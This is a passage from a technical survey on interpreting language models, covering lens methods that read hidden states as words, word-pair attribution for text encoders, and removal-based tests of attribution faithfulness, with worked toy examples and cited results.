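| "superb" | (0, 2) | 0.45 | 0.45 | −2 |

Both cosines rank "Oscar" first, but deleting it changes nothing. The whole logit of 2 comes from "superb".

Static vectors also give a word and a label the same cosine in every text. In the "not good" model, adding "good" raises the logit by 2 in one text and lowers it by 1 in another, so a constant score can't match both. The cosine between a contextual embedding and a label can change from text to text. But in "not good", the embedding of "good" also contains information from "not", so its closeness to a label can't be credited to "good" alone.

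## Can a hidden vector be read as a word?

Lens methods translate a hidden state into words to show what it contains. For example, an analyst might apply a lens to the state at "good" in "not good", halfway through a language model's layers, and get "bad", "poor" and "disappointing", none of which appears in the text.

### One procedure, two sets of reference vectors

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, point out that several lenses share the same procedure:

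1. Choose a set of reference vectors, each with a description in words.
2. Score the hidden state against every reference vector.
3. Return the descriptions with the highest scores.

The embedding lens compares a hidden vector with the model's static embeddings by cosine similarity. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, normalises the vector and takes its dot product with each row of the unembedding matrix. This treats an early layer as if it were the last and shows which tokens the model would then predict.

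Reading a hidden vector as a word can work because residual connections make the final state a sum of what all the layers add, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). An early state may already contain much of that sum.

Both lenses compare every layer with the same reference vectors, so they assume that a direction means the same thing throughout the network. Suppose "good" has the output vector (1, 0), "bad" has (0, 1), and a middle layer's hidden state is (3, 1). The logit lens gives "good" a score of 3 and "bad" a score of 1. But if the remaining layers swap the two coordinates, the final state is (1, 3) and the model predicts "bad". *U-Space* (2026) describes the logit lens as treating the remaining layers as the identity, which changes nothing. This approximation is fair near the output but poor in early layers, where the lens often returns fragments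 of unrelated words. The embedding lens makes a similar assumption about the layers between the input and the hidden state.

### Weights and gradients as words

The same procedure can describe the model's weights. A neuron in a feed-forward block has two vectors, a key and a value. It compares the hidden state with the key and adds a multiple of the value to the hidden state. Scoring the value vector against the vocabulary therefore shows which tokens the neuron promotes. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this idea to all the weights of a transformer, including attention heads, whose matrices give scores for pairs of tokens. The method doesn't require running the model on any text.

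In one experiment, the top three layers of GPT-2 were trained to classify film reviews, and the changes in their weights were projected onto the vocabulary. Many of the changes, or their negatives, corresponded to words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This pattern appeared in weights that respond to the hidden state, such as the feed-forward keys, but not in the weights that write to it, the feed-forward values and attention output weights. The word lists suggest what the classifier learned to detect in general, but they don't show which words affected its prediction for a particular review.

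Dar and colleagues also used the vocabulary to connect two models. They converted hidden states from a larger GPT-2 into token scores, then converted the scores into the coordinates of the smaller, fine-tuned model and passed them to its top layers. The combined classifier reached about 70% accuracy on film reviews with 3 of 11 random seeds. It did no better than chance with the other eight, so the shared vocabulary space provides at best a rough translation between models.

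*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) applies the logit lens to training gradients, which measure how the model's error changes with its weights. Attribution methods instead use gradients with respect to input embeddings. For a text of n tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of n products, each combining a vector from the forward pass with one from the backward pass, so an analyst can read n vectors instead of thousands of neurons.

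At the final hidden state, the gradient is a weighted sum of output vectors. If the correct token is "Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1, "London" 0.6 and "Chicago" 0.3, the gradient is

−0.9 × Paris + 0.6 × London + 0.3 × Chicago.

Katz and colleagues used the lens to read the gradients for teaching GPT-2 to continue "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". In most layers, the lowest-ranked token was "Paris", and related words such as "Macron" also appeared. Early layers were harder to interpret. The target ranks at the bottom because training subtracts a multiple of the gradient, which moves the state toward "Paris".

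They also tested the interpretation by adding a multiple of the target token's output vector to one layer's weights. For single edits, this changed the model's answer about as reliably as established editing methods did, but it generalised less well to paraphrases than one of them, ROME. The edit shows that these directions can control the output, which a readable word list alone would not show.

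### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, replaces the assumption of shared coordinates with a measurement. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t would move the final-layer state at that position and every later one. They average the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

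J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

To read a hidden state h, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual output steps:

softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the example with swapped coordinates, J_ℓ performs the swap, so it turns (3, 1) into (1, 3) and the lens correctly returns "bad".

Including later positions matters because a model can compute information at one position and use it at a later one. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well appear later in the sentence. Averaging over prompts is meant to capture which words a hidden state tends to make the model produce across texts, rather than in one text.

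This average can be wrong for a particular text. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state records the presence of "good", and the later layers treat it as the toy model does. Its slope for "positive" is 2 without "not" and −1 with it. If one text in ten contains "not", the average slope is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. In "not good", the lens would therefore show this coordinate as evidence for "positive", although increasing it would lower the "positive" logit.

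*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of a direction in the averaged matrix is the product of three factors: the average size of its effect, how consistent the effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. The lens therefore favours lasting information, such as a document's topic, over information whose effect depends on the surrounding words, such as negation.

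They also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the variation in hidden states, however small. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the lens to the best linear prediction of the output, with corrections for nonlinear layers and for hidden states that aren't normally distributed. The second correction could be large because real hidden states contain a few extreme values, as Ostrow and colleagues note.

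### Changing the concept to change the answer

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words their lens returns affect the model's answers. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returned "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens also gives each vocabulary token a direction in the hidden state. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

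On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before computing the answer. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the "spider" direction already contains some of "8".

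In another test, the researchers found directions without the lens by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same concept. They split each direction into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, or 6% when the researchers held the lens directions fixed.

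The Jacobian lens also found known intermediate concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets of test prompts, though the advantage was small on two. Both did better than the tuned lens, which uses a separate map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. Because of this training, the tuned lens tends to return the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) works on extending it to longer phrases. The lens also returns an unordered list, so an analyst who sees both "not" and "good" in it can't tell whether the model had connected them.

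### Review and replication

A researcher Anthropic invited to review the work found the swaps in multi-step problems convincing. The reviewer also reproduced several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. The reviewer recommended the lens for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but considered it less useful for confirming them because its false-positive rate is unclear.

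An independent test on GPT-2 measured how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 to build the Jacobian lens made little difference.

This result contradicts Anthropic's findings less than it may seem to. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they consider acceptable because the lens is meant to reveal intermediate concepts. In the GPT-2 test, the Jacobian lens also lost on each of the five following tokens, which is more troubling because its average includes later positions. But the test didn't look for known intermediate concepts or swap any of them. It also used very small models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters,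 and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Whether the Jacobian lens is useful for small models remains uncertain.

### LatentLens: comparing contexts with contexts

LatentLens (Krojer et al.) uses contextual embeddings as its references. It runs a large collection of sentences through the model and stores hidden states from several layers. To read a new hidden state, it finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity and returns their words with the sentences around them. It can match states from different layers, so it doesn't rely on states at the same depth sharing the same coordinates.

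Krojer and colleagues tested the method on vision-language models, which convert patches of an image into vectors and process them alongside the vectors for words. These image tokens don't correspond to particular words, so it isn't obvious what a lens should return for them. The references came from about 3 million image captions. The table shows the share of image tokens with an interpretable description, averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested.

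| Lens | Reference vectors | Interpretable image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | Stored contextual embeddings | 68% |
| Embedding lens | Static input embeddings | 32% |
| Logit lens | Rows of the unembedding matrix | 24% |

The researchers used GPT-5 to judge the descriptions. They gave it the image, with a box around the patch and its neighbours, and the top five words from one lens. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. The researchers compared 1,020 of GPT-5's judgements with human judgements and found substantial agreement (a Cohen's κ of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, the criterion is generous, because one loosely related word out of five is enough.

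The logit lens scored low partly because it predicts the next token instead of describing the current input. For an image of the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned plausible continuations such as "potato".

In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced low scores in three models to a few stored contextual embeddings that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each coordinate using its own average and spread removed the problem and raised the scores to roughly 50% to 80% across the layers.

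The 68% figure doesn't apply to text. A hidden state at the word "good" will probably be close to stored states for "good" in similar sentences, so a lens that only repeated the input word could look accurate. A useful test would check whether the retrieved sentences reveal something about the context, such as the negation in "not good". Krojer and colleagues also didn't study whether the content they found affects the model's output, even for images.

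### Why a readable word is not an attribution

A lens describes a hidden state, while an attribution assigns credit to input words. The two can differ because the hidden state at one word's position can contain content from other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* showed that after BERT's first layer, most of a typical hidden state already comes from other tokens.

The same study found that a token could still usually be identified from its hidden state, though less reliably in later layers. It trained a map from hidden states back to input embeddings, then looked for the nearest token in the same text. The token at a position was also typically the largest single contributor to the hidden state there, even when the other tokens together contributed more. A lens that returns "good" at the position of "good" can therefore be correct even when most of the state comes from other words.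 If it returns "disappointing", that alone doesn't show whether "good", "not" or an earlier sentence was responsible.

The model may also not use content that a lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage, and the lens returned "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the question asked for the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it. The swap had almost no effect when the task was to continue the passage, and Claude still wrote in Spanish.

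The lens also missed information that the model used. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers for the line length appeared in the lens.

Sentiment classification seems to depend little on what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a wide range of layers, sparing tokens that the model was already likely to output. Accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but sentiment classification was essentially unaffected. An analyst who saw "disappointing" in the lens output midway through a review would therefore need further evidence that it influenced the label. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) says more generally that lenses are tools for observation and don't establish causal mechanisms by themselves.

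### Combining a lens with an attribution

An attribution method can explain any number that the model computes, including a lens score. For a chosen token, the Jacobian lens score before normalisation is v · h, where h is the hidden state and v is the token's lens direction. The analyst can attribute this score to the input words to find which ones produced the concept. If the gradient norm is used as the attribution method, the calculation has the same form as the Jacobian Scopes but starts from an intermediate layer. The analyst can then remove v from the hidden state and measure how the prediction changes.

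As an invented example, suppose that a hidden state in the toy classifier has a direction for "disappointing", with a score of s = 2gn. It is 2 when both "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise. The classifier's logit is

f = 2g − 0.5n − 1.5s,

which is the original toy model written in two steps. For "not good", the Shapley values of s are 1 for each word. Setting s to 0 raises the logit from −1.5 to 1.5, so the concept contributes −3. Multiplying each word's share of s by −1.5 gives its effect through the concept.

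| Word | Direct effect | Effect through "disappointing" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

The totals are the same Shapley values as before, but the table also shows why "good" gets only 0.5. The word "good" supports "positive" directly, but it also helps produce a concept that counts against "positive".

In a real network, the lens direction may capture only part of the concept, so removing it would understate the concept's effect. The later layers may also use the concept nonlinearly, so multiplying two numbers won't give its effect. The analyst can check the second step by removing the direction and running the rest of the model. If the prediction doesn't change, the direction made no difference to it, even if the lens clearly returned the word.

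## Which words make two texts similar in an embedding space?

A text encoder turns a text into one vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Sentence transformers, a common type, run the text through a transformer and usually average the final hidden states of its tokens. Search engines use encoders to find documents whose vectors are close to a query's vector.

An encoder can also serve as a classifier. To sort film reviews without any labelled examples, an analyst can encode a short description of each label, such as "great movie" and "awful movie", and give each review the label whose description has the nearest vector. If labelled reviews are available, the analyst can instead give each new review the label of the nearest labelled review.

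When a model compares two texts, the output to explain is their similarity, usually a cosine or a dot product. A Siamese encoder applies the same network to both inputs, while a dual encoder can use two different networks, as CLIP does for images and captions.

### Why the scores belong to pairs of words

The simplest encoder averages the static embeddings of a text's words. If one text has m words with vectors aᵢ and the other has n words with vectors bⱼ, the dot product of the two averages is

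(1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ.

The similarity is exactly the sum of one term for each pair of words, one from each text. Suppose the review is "superb film", with the vectors (1, 2) for "superb" and (3, 0) for "film". The label description is "great movie", with (0, 2) for "great" and (2, 0) for "movie".

| | "great" | "movie" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "film" | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
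| **Total** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

If "awful" has the vector (0, −2), the similarity to "awful movie" is only 1, so the review gets the label "great movie". The strongest pair in the table is "film" and "movie", but it adds 1.5 to both labels' scores, so it doesn't affect the choice. The entire difference of 2 comes from "superb", which scores 1 with "great" and −1 with "awful". As with generative models, explaining why a text gets one label requires comparing that label with the other.

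An ordinary attribution method can score the review's words alone if the label description is held fixed. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) does this for search, replacing the query's words with padding tokens while leaving the document unchanged. But a total for each word doesn't show which words matched. Suppose the review and the label description have two words each. If the first words match each other and so do the second words, the four pair scores could be 1, 0, 0 and 1. If each text's first word matches the other's second word instead, the scores could be 0, 1, 1 and 0. Every word has a total of 1 in both cases.

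The pair scores divide up the similarity, but they don't predict the effect of deleting a word. Deleting either "superb" or "film" leaves the similarity to "great movie" at 3, because the remaining word makes up the whole average.

### Integrated Jacobians

A deep encoder's layers mix the words, so its vector doesn't split into one part per word. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends Integrated Gradients to score pairs of words, one from each text. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

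Integrated Gradients explains a single number, whereas an encoder e outputs a vector with hundreds of coordinates. Its slopes therefore form a Jacobian, with one slope for each output coordinate k and input coordinate i. The integrated Jacobian J is the average of these slopes along the straight line from a reference input r to the text x. Completeness holds for each output coordinate separately:

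eₖ(x) − eₖ(r) = Σᵢ Jₖᵢ(x) × (xᵢ − rᵢ).

The same equation holds for the other text, y, with its own reference s. Multiplying the two equations and adding up the results over k gives

[e(x) − e(r)] · [e(y) − e(s)] = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

where

Aᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × [Σₖ Jₖᵢ(x) Jₖⱼ(y)] × (yⱼ − sⱼ).

The attribution matrix A has about 236 million entries for two 20-token sentences with 768 coordinates per token. Summing the entries for each pair of tokens, one from each sentence, reduces it to a 20-by-20 table. For averaged static embeddings, with zero vectors as references, the result is the word-pair table above.

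Multiplying out the left-hand side shows what the scores add up to:

e(x) · e(y) − e(r) · e(y) − e(x) · e(s) + e(r) · e(s).

The first term is the similarity between the two texts. If the reference has zero similarity to every input, the other three terms are zero, so the scores sum to the similarity.

### The exact and approximate versions

To meet this condition exactly, Möller and colleagues use a sequence of padding tokens as the reference and subtract its vector from every text's vector, which makes the reference's own vector zero. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, so they use the dot product instead. Both changes alter the similarities, so the model needs fine-tuning afterwards.

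They measured the cost on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. For S-MPNet, their best sentence transformer, the correlation between cosines and human ratings fell from 0.876 to 0.859. For a model built from plain RoBERTa, it fell from 0.861 to 0.777. The dot products that the matrix explains did worse, at 0.826 for the adjusted S-MPNet. (Dividing every entry by the lengths of the two text vectors would make the matrix sum to the cosine instead.)

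The approximate version leaves the model unchanged and assumes that the three extra terms are close to zero. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) applies this version to CLIP, with a black image and a sequence of padding tokens as references. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) states that the approximate scores correlate "sufficiently" with the exact ones, but gives no number.

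The assumption needs particular care when both inputs are texts. If a Siamese encoder compares texts by cosine similarity and both texts have the same reference, the last term compares the reference with itself and equals 1. If two sentences have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the reference, the pair scores sum to 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.6, twice the similarity they are meant to explain. Checking the extra terms takes only a few runs of the encoder.

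Numerical error is a separate problem, and it grows with the number of layers between the scored vectors and the output. For S-MPNet, the sum of the scores for the hidden states at layer 9 differed from the total by about 0.005 with 50 points on the path. Similar accuracy at layer 7 required 1,000 points, and the errors for earlier layers had not started to shrink with 2,500 points.

Researchers therefore often score pairs of hidden states instead of pairs of input words. In an example from Möller and colleagues, the layer-9 scores connect "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. Because a hidden state combines information from several words, these scores don't show that the input word "good" matched "bad".

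### BiLRP

BiLRP is the relevance-propagation counterpart of integrated Jacobians. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced it as a way of passing relevance from pairs of neurons in one layer to pairs in the layer below. The calculation can treat the two texts separately:

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ LRPₖ(x)ᵢ × LRPₖ(y)ⱼ.

LRPₖ(x)ᵢ is the relevance that input coordinate i of text x receives when LRP explains coordinate k of the text's vector. BiLRP multiplies the relevance scores from the two texts and adds up the products over k. It needs one backward pass for each coordinate of each text's vector, or 1,536 passes for two vectors of 768 numbers. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, report that this takes about two minutes on an older graphics processor. The results for a sentence can be reused in other pairs, which helps if the same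 label descriptions are compared with many reviews.

BiLRP needs no reference input, but its results depend on the propagation rules. Vasileiou and Eberle treat attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, and biases absorb some of the relevance, so the scores add up to somewhat less than the full similarity.

A simpler alternative, Hessian × Product, extends gradient times input to pairs. It multiplies the two input coordinates by the second derivative of the similarity with respect to both.

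### What the scores show about encoders

On 1,000 sentence pairs from the STS benchmark, Möller and colleagues found that the 5% of token pairs with the largest scores, positive or negative, added up to 77% of the similarity on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. In many sentence pairs, the sum of the largest scores is too large or has the wrong sign, and the smaller scores offset the error. The standard deviation fell below 5% only when at least 78% of the token pairs were included. A heatmap that shows only the largest scores can therefore misrepresent a particular prediction.

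Many scores were negative, including 38% of those for layer 11. In one example, "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and lowered its similarity to the other sentence. When the researchers scored the encoder's final token vectors instead, 95% of the scores were positive and the effect of "poorly" disappeared. Comparing only the final vectors could therefore miss mismatches that appear in earlier layers.

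Nouns and verbs were prominent among the highest scores. Vasileiou and Eberle found a similar pattern with BiLRP on all 1,379 test pairs of the benchmark. For SBERT, a sentence transformer fine-tuned for similarity, the most relevant combinations were noun with noun, noun with the separator token, and noun with verb. They summed the scores for each combination, which favors word classes that occur often. But Opitz and colleagues cite an experiment with specially constructed sentences, where shared nouns also affected similarity more than shared predicates did.

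The match between the two sentences' separator tokens made the largest positive contribution to similarity in plain BERT with averaged hidden states. This match does not reflect meaning, since both sentences have a separator. BERT's similarities correlated at only 0.47 with human ratings, compared with 0.85 for SBERT, where the separator match was much weaker. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) looks for a related fault in text encoders, where inserting certain tokens into one sentence of an arbitrary pair shifts the pair's similarity.

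On 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, SBERT and BERT relied mainly on matches between identical or closely related words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancers". Their similarity scores were more accurate for pairs that people rated as similar than for pairs rated as different. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that word matching is enough to recognise similar sentences, but that recognising different ones may require handling negation.

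Negation is a known weakness of text embeddings. Opitz and colleagues describe a test in which search models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than a random ranking. A classifier that assigns the nearest label could likewise easily place "not good" close to "good".

### Encoders with visible matches

Some encoders calculate the similarity score directly from token matches. ColBERT keeps one vector per token, finds the closest document token for each query token, and adds up these best similarities. In the "superb film" example, before any averaging, "superb" would match "great" with a similarity of 4 and "film" would match "movie" with 6, for a total of 10. But each token's vector also depends on the surrounding text, so Opitz and colleagues warn that a match between two token vectors isn't necessarily a match between the two input words.

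*Xetrieval* (2026) describes documents using sparse features rather than words. These features are directions in the embedding space that people can label in ordinary language. They can capture a shared topic that no single pair of words expresses, but they don't identify which words make the texts similar.

### How well do pair scores do in tests?

Completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the similarity, doesn't by itself show that the right word pairs get the credit. Möller and colleagues call their exact scores provably correct because they have this property.

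Vasileiou and Eberle tested the pairs more directly by fine-tuning BERT to count matching nouns in two sentences. The model learned the task well, with a correlation of 0.89 on test data. A correct explanation should highlight the matching nouns and nothing else. The average cosine similarity between this correct explanation and the scores was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a plain comparison of token embeddings and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. However, the task involves only identical words, so it doesn't test whether BiLRP can explain a match between "superb" and "great".

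They also tested BiLRP on ordinary sentences by adding tokens in order of relevance and measuring how quickly the text's vector approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP did best, but because they summed each token's pair scores to get this order, the test supports BiLRP's ranking of single tokens, not its choice of pairs.

Moeller and colleagues did test integrated Jacobians on pairs in CLIP, though each pair consists of a word and a part of an image. When they replaced an object in each of 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one, the score between the object's name and its region of the image fell in 95% of cases. On 500 captions generated from templates, it fell in 74%. With the original CLIP model, the highest-scoring part of the image lay inside the named object 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the next best method.

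*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) introduces FIXLIP and compares it with the same method. One test combined four pictures into a single image and measured the share of the attribution that correctly linked or separated words and pictures. Random attributions score 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
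|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for single tokens | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIXLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Single-token scores fail with four objects because they can't show which word belongs to which picture. Integrated Jacobians did best on this test but did poorly when the researchers removed or inserted tokens in order of importance. Baniecki and colleagues think the method did poorly there because it scores only pairs with one token from each input, which leaves out the tokens' separate effects and the interactions between tokens in the same input.

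This omission also affects text, because the similarity between "not good" and "bad" depends on "not" and "good" together, and the matrix has no entry for two words in the same text. It can only split their combined effect between the entries for "not" with "bad" and "good" with "bad".

FIXLIP masks random tokens in both inputs and fits a surrogate model with a coefficient for every token and every pair of tokens, including pairs within the same input. Because a dual encoder processes its inputs separately, 1,000 masked versions of each input provide a million similarities from 2,000 encoder runs. The same shortcut works with sentence encoders. FIXLIP predicted the similarity of masked inputs much better than the other methods tested, whose predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true values. However, it was the only one fitted to such inputs.

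*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies integrated Jacobians to CLIP, a model of images and text, and uses the resulting pair scores to predict which parts of a scene people look at when they hear a sentence. Agreement with human gaze is evidence of plausibility. For text alone, the evidence for pair scores comes mainly from the noun-counting task and from older encoders such as BERT and SBERT, so an analyst who uses the scores on a newer embedding model should test them by changing the matched words.

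## Do removal tests show that an attribution is faithful?

The usual way to test an attribution is to remove the words it ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. If the model depended on those words, its confidence should fall sharply. The test needs no human judgement of the words, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's rule for tests of faithfulness. Most comparisons in earlier sections use some form of this test, so its flaws weaken much of the evidence for preferring one method to another.

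### Deletion curves and the ERASER scores

A deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as the analyst removes words, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the ranking is good, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. For an insertion curve, the analyst starts from an empty text and adds words in the same order, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early.

Two related scores have become standard. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced them with a benchmark of seven datasets. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted class for text x, and r is the rationale, then

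comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A high comprehensiveness score means that removing the rationale greatly reduced the model's confidence. A low sufficiency score means that the rationale alone keeps that confidence nearly unchanged, so lower is better, despite the name. If a method scores every token, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn as the rationale and average the results.

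The toy model gives "not good" a probability of 0.82 of being negative. The table tests each word as the rationale.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| "good" | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

Both scores favour "not". Leave-one-out and Shapley values also rank "not" first, so they do equally well on this test. But "good" supports "negative" according to leave-one-out and counts against it according to the Shapley value. The test can't detect this difference because it uses only the order of the words, not the sizes or signs of their scores.

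DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings for comparison. The table gives their results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
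| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention preserved less confidence than random words did. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank the same methods differently. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets but did worse on sufficiency in five of them. LIME's good results are less surprising, since it computes its scores by removing words and measuring how the output changes.

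### The out-of-distribution objection

Keeping only 5% of a review leaves a few disconnected words, which are out of distribution for a model trained on whole reviews. Suppose a classifier tends to answer "negative" when a text is fragmented. Removing words from a positive review would then lower its positive score whichever words were chosen. Sara Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, arguing that a drop could come from lost evidence or from the unfamiliar input.

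Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a different basis. They argue that for a single trained model, removing the words clearly caused the drop. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, and the model's response to an unfamiliar input also depends on things it didn't learn from data, such as its random starting weights.

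They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking any word leaves only a mask token, an input that never occurred in training. The importance of "superb" is then the output for "superb" minus the output for the mask token, which depends largely on chance.

How a word is removed also matters. Hase and colleagues trained ten versions each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, removed the same random tokens in five different ways, and compared the resulting accuracy. Replacing tokens with mask tokens and hiding them from the attention layers lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on short review sentences, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using mask tokens. For RoBERTa, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 5 points more than hiding them.

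Averaging over likely replacement words often gave the lowest accuracy, by more than 10 points. Hase and colleagues take low accuracy as a sign that the input is unfamiliar to the model, but a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by supplying evidence for the wrong label. In either case, comprehensiveness scores can be compared only between studies that remove words in the same way.

### Retraining after removal

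ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", makes incomplete inputs familiar by training new models on them. Hooker and colleagues designed it for images, and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Score the tokens of every text in the dataset.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text, train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
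3. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.
4. Do the same with random tokens. Performance should fall further with a faithful attribution.

The new models can use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose the original model relies only on "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it". An attribution that highlights "great" is correct, but it fails the test if a new model trained without that word learns from "liked" and performs just as well. ROAR therefore measures both what the original model used and how much evidence remains in the data.

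Madsen and colleagues propose Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the scores with each new model before masking the next 10%. "Liked" should then get a high score and be masked too. On an artificial dataset where four of 16 features carried the same information, the recursive version matched the correct result, but ordinary ROAR did not.

Each test's summary score is the area between the performance curves for random and chosen tokens, divided by the largest possible area. Reaching that maximum would require performance to fall immediately to the level of a fully masked text. An attribution method that scores 0% is no better than random choice. The table gives some of the results for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa. SNLI is the sentence-pair dataset on which e-SNLI is based, and bAbI-3 is an artificial reasoning task.

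| Model and dataset | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, short review sentences | 16% | 8% | 28% | 38% |
| LSTM, SNLI | 37% | 19% | −11% | −14% |
| RoBERTa, short review sentences | not tested | 26% | 19% | 33% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | not tested | 51% | 41% | 57% |
| RoBERTa, bAbI-3 | not tested | 34% | 22% | −28% |

Integrated Gradients came first in three rows and last in the other two. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method for all models and tasks, and that Integrated Gradients is rarely worth 50 times the computation of a plain gradient.

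Each point on a curve requires training new models, five in this study. More importantly, none of them is the model that made the original prediction. Madsen and colleagues accept that the test evaluates an attribution method for a type of model, not for a particular trained model.

Masking can also leak the correct label. Because the attribution explains that label, masking may remove "bad" from negative reviews but leave it in positive ones, such as a review that calls a film "not bad". A new model trained on the masked data can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make an attribution method look worse than it is, but not better.

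### Soft perturbation

Soft perturbation removes tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding 90% of the time and otherwise becomes a zero vector. The analyst doesn't have to choose a cut-off, and the sizes of the scores affect the result.

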